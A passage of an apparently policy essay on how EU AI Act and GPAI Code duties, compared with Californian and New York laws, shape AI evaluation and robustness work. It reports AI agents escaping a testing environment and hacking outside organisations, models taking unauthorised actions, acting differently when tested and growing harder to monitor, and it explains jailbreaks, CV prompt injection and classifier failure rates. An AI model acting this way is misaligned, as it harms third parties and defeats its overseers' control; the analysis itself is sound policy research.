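The Code could change this calculation because it requires companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. That includes the possibility that their tests understated the model's abilities. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous if its true score is above 70. If the test could understate ability by 20 points, the company should restrict any model that scores above 50. If a better test could understate ability by only 5 points, the limit would be 65. The company could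 then release a model that scored 60 on both tests, but only by relying on the better test.

A developer with a safe model would then have a good reason to improve its tests. But each company defines its own risk levels, and the Code only requires an "appropriate" margin. A company that chose a five-point margin for both tests would gain nothing from the better one, so the incentive depends on the AI Office challenging margins that are too small.

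### Tests become less reliable with age

An evaluation can also get worse without anyone changing it. AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than in normal use. Companies can also train new models on data that includes questions from older tests. A test that gave useful results two years ago may therefore be a poor measure of a current model.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that regulators now demand. If that is right, researchers will need evidence that more behavioural tests cannot provide, such as evidence from a model's internal workings.

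This makes evaluation different from most techniques in the historical cases. A carmaker that stopped its research in 1975 still had a working catalytic converter in 1980, but an AI developer that stops improving its evaluations will gradually know less about each new model. If no better test exists, the greater uncertainty should lead to a wider safety margin under the Code, so weak techniques would not make compliance easier.

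### What developers were already doing

Developers began testing for dangerous abilities before the AI Act required it. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks that relied on such tests. The Act therefore cannot be the reason this kind of evaluation exists, although it may affect how many companies do it and how well.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared what appears to be a draft of the Code with documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The Georgetown research centre CSET (2025) nevertheless concluded that the final Code went far beyond industry practice. It cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies described substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism.

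These findings are compatible, because most measures may have had a precedent at some company even if no company followed them all, and a policy document does not show how carefully anyone ran a test. The findings suggest that the Code would first spread evaluation methods from leading developers to the rest. To show that it also produced better methods, researchers would need to compare the tests companies used before and after the duty began, preferably on the same models.

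Spending and staffing figures would help too, but few are public. The Code requires adequate staff, time and computing power without setting minimum amounts. Companies have to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this because it limits public scrutiny of the companies' practices.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, technical discussions with companies remain the "first tool of choice". If these are not enough, the AI Office can demand information, require companies to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn.

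The AI Office can also test models itself, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as a step to take when a company's information is insufficient. This power could leave developers with less to gain from avoiding better tests. If the AI Office might run the university's method after release, a developer would probably prefer to learn the result beforehand, when fixing a problem is cheaper.

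That threat is credible only if the AI Office has people who can run such tests. In 2025 the Code's chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing. The Scientific Panel has 60 members.

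The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the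 companies monitored the use of their models.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development. If the exclusion applied to every unreleased model, the AI Office would have little power during the period when a developer learns most about what its model can do.

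In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which researchers and campaigners warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that formal proceedings could begin that month (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

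Public accounts of these requests mention no dispute over whether a company's tests were advanced enough, and data protection fines have rarely raised a similar question. Developers will not know how strict "at least state-of-the-art" is until the AI Office rejects an evaluation that most of the industry would have accepted.

### Standards and best practices in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter version that would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk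 of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law.

| | GPAI Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of evaluation | At least the state of the art, beyond best practice | The company describes how it uses standards and best practices | Similar to SB 53 |
| External evaluators | Required, with exceptions | The company discloses how far it used them | Similar to SB 53 |
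| Effect of a better test from a university | Companies have to match it once it counts as state of the art | No direct duty to adopt it | No direct duty to adopt it |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American laws create less of a ratchet, because a developer that invents a better test does not automatically make its own duty stricter. They also put less pressure on companies that lag behind, because a company can lawfully report that no outside evaluator tested its model, even if it never looked for one.

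But SB 53 also requires companies to follow their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. If a developer commits to running the university's test on every new model and later skips it, California can fine the company, but it can't fine a rival for skipping the test if the rival never mentioned it.

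## Making AI systems robust: when no technique is good enough

A good evaluation can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but the developer needs safeguards to stop people from using that ability, and nobody has built any that always work. Some attackers use a *jailbreak*, a request worded to make a model ignore its safeguards. Others use a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in a document or web page that the model reads.

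EU rules address the unsolved problem of robustness in two different ways. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness, which depends partly on what accepted techniques can achieve. Under the GPAI Code, developers of the most capable models should have safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and should proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. If no technique is good enough, a high-risk system can probably still be sold, but such a general-purpose model should stay off the market.

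### How often safeguards fail

In January 2025 Anthropic reported that *classifiers*, separate filters that check requests and answers, cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one of its models from 86% to 4.4%, in a test using 10,000 prompts the company had generated itself. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get around those of another model released six months later. Developers made these gains before the AI Office could enforce the Code's duty.

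According to AIxploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of dangerous request. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure is little evidence of how well it would block a new technique. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks full robustness is "probably impossible" for any model.

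### The same 5% under two duties

Consider two products whose safeguards fail in 5% of serious attempts, at a time when nobody can do better.

The first sorts job applications, and some applicants hide an instruction in their CV that tells the software to rank them first. If 100 applicants try this, about five succeed. Article 15 requires defences against such manipulated inputs, but only ones that suit the circumstances and the risks, and Article 8 requires the generally acknowledged state of the art to be taken into account. A provider that uses the best accepted filters therefore has a strong case that it complies. Under Article 9, it also has to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and it can argue that a recruiter will interview those five people before hiring any of them. That argument would be weaker if the software rejected people without a human check. But the provider would still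 be the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and Article 9 may not cover a risk that nobody can reduce.

The second product is a general-purpose model that can help plan serious cyberattacks. An attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Without improving the filter, the developer can cut this to about 14% per account by closing accounts after three blocked requests. Suppose 350 people a year try, with one account each, and about 50 succeed. If each success causes €50,000 of damage, the total is €2.5 million a year, which a developer could reasonably call acceptable for a widely used product. But if one in a thousand successes leads to an attack costing €10 billion, the expected damage is €500 million a year.

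Under the Code, the developer cannot defend the second figure by pointing out that its rivals' filters are no better. It can keep the model off the market, offer it only to vetted customers, or add safeguards and assess the risk again (Samwald et al.). The developer also has to allow for attackers who may get around the safeguards, so it should treat a measured failure rate of 5% as higher than 5%.

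The EU's new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent combines the two approaches. According to a recital in the amending regulation, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, safeguards are adequate if they both align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

| | High-risk systems | GPAI Code | Ban on sexual images without consent |
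|---|---|---|---|
| Required level | Appropriate, in view of accepted practice; remaining risk acceptable | Risk acceptable, with a safety margin | In line with the state of the art, and effective |
| Who judges first | Provider | Developer | Provider |
| If 5% is the best anyone can do | Provider can probably sell | Developer has to restrict or withhold the model if 5% is too high | Provider may have to withdraw the system |
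| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 | December 2026 |

### What "nobody can do better" leaves out

A developer can usually make a filter catch more misuse by letting it block more harmless requests. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are serious attempts at misuse. On its normal setting, the filter stops 95 of them and wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless requests. On a stricter setting, it stops 99 but wrongly blocks 30,000. So 5% is the lowest failure rate anyone can achieve only if customers will not accept more wrongly blocked requests.

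Under Article 15, a provider could probably choose the normal setting and point out that its competitors do the same. A developer that had to meet a 1% limit would need the stricter setting, which would annoy many more customers. It could win them back with a filter that stopped 99 attempts and blocked only 5,000 harmless requests. An acceptability gate can therefore give a developer a reason to keep doing research after its product goes on sale, because it loses business as long as it relies on the crude technique.

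Fable 5 is an example of this drawback. The Decoder reports that the new classifier flags more harmless requests in everyday coding, although users had already complained that the model was too restrictive.

### Why the high-risk duties will start late

The duties for software that sorts job applications were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028. According to its recitals, the delays were due to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up authorities and approval systems.

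The standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. National standards bodies send its experts, many of whom work for companies that will have to follow the standards. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies.

The committee had a hard task. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the Act did not become law until August 2024, so the experts started work on a text that was still changing. Existing international standards mostly covered how an organisation manages its own risks, while the Commission wanted standards that protect people's health, safety and rights. Experts from many countries had to agree, often while doing their ordinary jobs. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC dropped a final vote for some drafts to save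 time. The standard on cybersecurity, which matters most for resisting attacks, is still unpublished.

Critics argue that the delay rewarded companies for not being ready. Companies supplied much of the committee's expertise, the committee finished late, and every provider gained at least a year without the duty, including those that had done nothing to prepare. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Carmakers that won extra time in 1973 had to show that they had tried in good faith to meet the limits, but the Omnibus gives AI providers extra time without conditions.

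The other reading of the delay is that the EU sensibly wanted standards in place before the robustness duty applied. Without them, thousands of small providers would each have had to guess what an "appropriate level" of robustness means, and many countries had no authority ready to tell them. This reading explains the delay better, because governments missed their own deadlines and no public evidence shows that companies slowed the committee on purpose. But standards are helpful rather than essential, and the EU did not always wait for them. The duty to mark AI-generated content started in August 2026 with a code of practice and guidelines instead.

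The final law also gives companies less reason to stall than the Commission's first version did. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Experts from regulated companies could then have postponed their employers' duties by working slowly on the standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so slow work on the standards delays the law only if legislators agree to another postponement.

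The rule for older systems is harder to defend. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A tool for sorting job applications that first went on sale in November 2027 could still be on the market in 2032 with safeguards that fail 5% of the time. If its provider redesigned it to better resist attacks, all the new requirements could apply. Small fixes should not count as significant changes, but the provider has a reason to keep its improvements small. The extended deadlines for medical devices created the same problem. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

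### A pass mark that the developer writes

The Code's requirement took effect on time, but each developer sets its own standard for meeting it. Samwald and colleagues require measurable risk levels based mainly on what the model can do, but do not specify how often a safeguard may fail.

In a hypothetical case, a finished model would earn €100 million a month, but its safeguards fail 5% of the time and the developer's own rules allow only 1%. Ordinary research would reduce the failure rate to 1% in six months, or in three months with an extra €150 million.

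| Developer's choice | Revenue lost | Extra research cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 1% limit and wait six months | €600 million | None | €600 million |
| Keep the 1% limit and do extra research | €300 million | €150 million | €450 million |
| Change the limit to 5% | None | None | None |

Under the gate, the extra research saves the developer €150 million if the limit holds, but the cheapest option is to rewrite the limit. Under Article 15, the developer could sell the model at once, so the same research would only add to its costs.

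Developers do rewrite their safety rules. Anthropic's safety policy used to promise that the company would stop scaling up or deploying its models if they approached dangerous abilities before adequate safeguards were ready. PC Gamer reports that the company dropped this commitment, and its headline attributes the decision to rivals pressing ahead regardless. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its own safety document, most of which dated from 2023. A rewrite can also make the rules stricter, and in 2023 OpenAI could hardly have anticipated the models of 2026.

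The Code makes it difficult for a signatory to loosen its criteria unnoticed. When a signatory changes its framework, it has to record how and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. For each model, it also has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. An official who saw the limit rise from 1% to 5% just before a launch would know to question the change. Whether the AI Office would then overrule the company is unknown, because no public case has depended on a developer's criteria.

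### Models weaker than one anybody can download

Under the Code, developers normally have to protect their models from theft, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. This commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, so the exemption covers more models as downloadable models improve. A thief would gain little from stealing an exempt model, and the developer could put the money saved to better use.

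It also means that one company's decision can reduce another's duty. If a rival releases a more capable open model in March, the Code allows the developer to stop protecting its older model, even if it considered theft a serious danger in February. The wording compares the models' capabilities rather than their dangers, and does not specify whether the open model has to be better at everything. A model specially trained in virology might be less capable overall than an open model but still be the one a terrorist would want.

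The exemption covers only theft. A developer still needs safeguards against misuse when a better model is freely available, although it may argue that its own failures add little to the danger. Anthropic argued similarly about Fable 5 that the information available through the jailbreak was already public and that other models could find it. If an authority always accepted this argument, the least careful developer would set the level of safeguards required of everyone.

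### Eighteen days in June

The US government also briefly imposed its own restrictions on a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on it, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos model for all users.

The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Amazon's chief executive discussed it with officials. People close to the matter told the newspaper that agencies within the same department had tested the model and approved its launch only days earlier.

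Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow, and that applying such a standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also began work on the new classifier. The government first let the company offer Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). The department's AI testing centre reviewed the safeguards, and the controls ended after 18 days. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique.

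This is the clearest case so far of a blocked product leading to a better safeguard. It also shows that the improvement can be narrow. The company had every reason to fix the flaw that officials had complained about, but little reason to look for others before it could sell again. A developer will invest in advance only if it knows roughly what it has to achieve, and this company could not have planned for the block, because Fable 5 had passed the government's tests a few days earlier.

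### Anthropic's withheld models

In November 2026 Anthropic said it was holding back products, though no one had ordered it to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until its filters against misuse were good enough for more capable models. Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, but for other reasons, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values.

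The pause on releases is a voluntary acceptability gate. Anthropic gives up revenue from the new models until its filters reach a standard it set itself, so better filters are worth money to it. If the incentive works, the company should be putting more people and computing power into safeguards, and its filters should improve.

There is some evidence of the first effect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Their work counts as investment in safety research if they improve techniques rather than only run existing ones.

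But Anthropic had started moving staff earlier, for a different reason. After Claude models took unauthorised actions during the summer, it assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. More than 100 protesters also gathered at the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Any of these could explain the later transfers just as well as the pause on releases could.

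There is no evidence yet of the second effect. Anthropic has not published its filters' failure rates from before and after the pause, and the staff figures come from the company. If it published both rates, measured with the same attacks and at the same false-alarm rate, outsiders could tell whether the extra staff had reduced failures.

The pause may also cost less than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors do not appear to have expected a heavy loss. A company can also profit from a model without selling it. In August Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but staff used it "heavily" for coding and for producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A gate that applied only to sales would not remove those benefits, but the Code's gate also covers a model's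 development and use. Amodei says Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another reward for safety work, which does not depend on the law. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Anthropic also wants rivals to adopt the techniques it publishes. In Puller's model, sharing a technique weakens the incentive to develop it, but a company whose reputation attracts better staff can still benefit from some techniques it gives away. Amodei has a stake in this account, and the pressure works only for practices that recruits can see from outside the company.

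A company will keep a voluntary gate only as long as it can bear the commercial losses. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could lose its lead during a long pause. Amodei wants Congress to make such pauses compulsory where safeguards are not ready, partly because they create incentives to build safer technology. He suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is needed, in which case developers would no longer set their own pass marks. The rule would also favour whichever company had the best filters when it took effect, so a developer that expects to be ahead has a commercial reason to support it.
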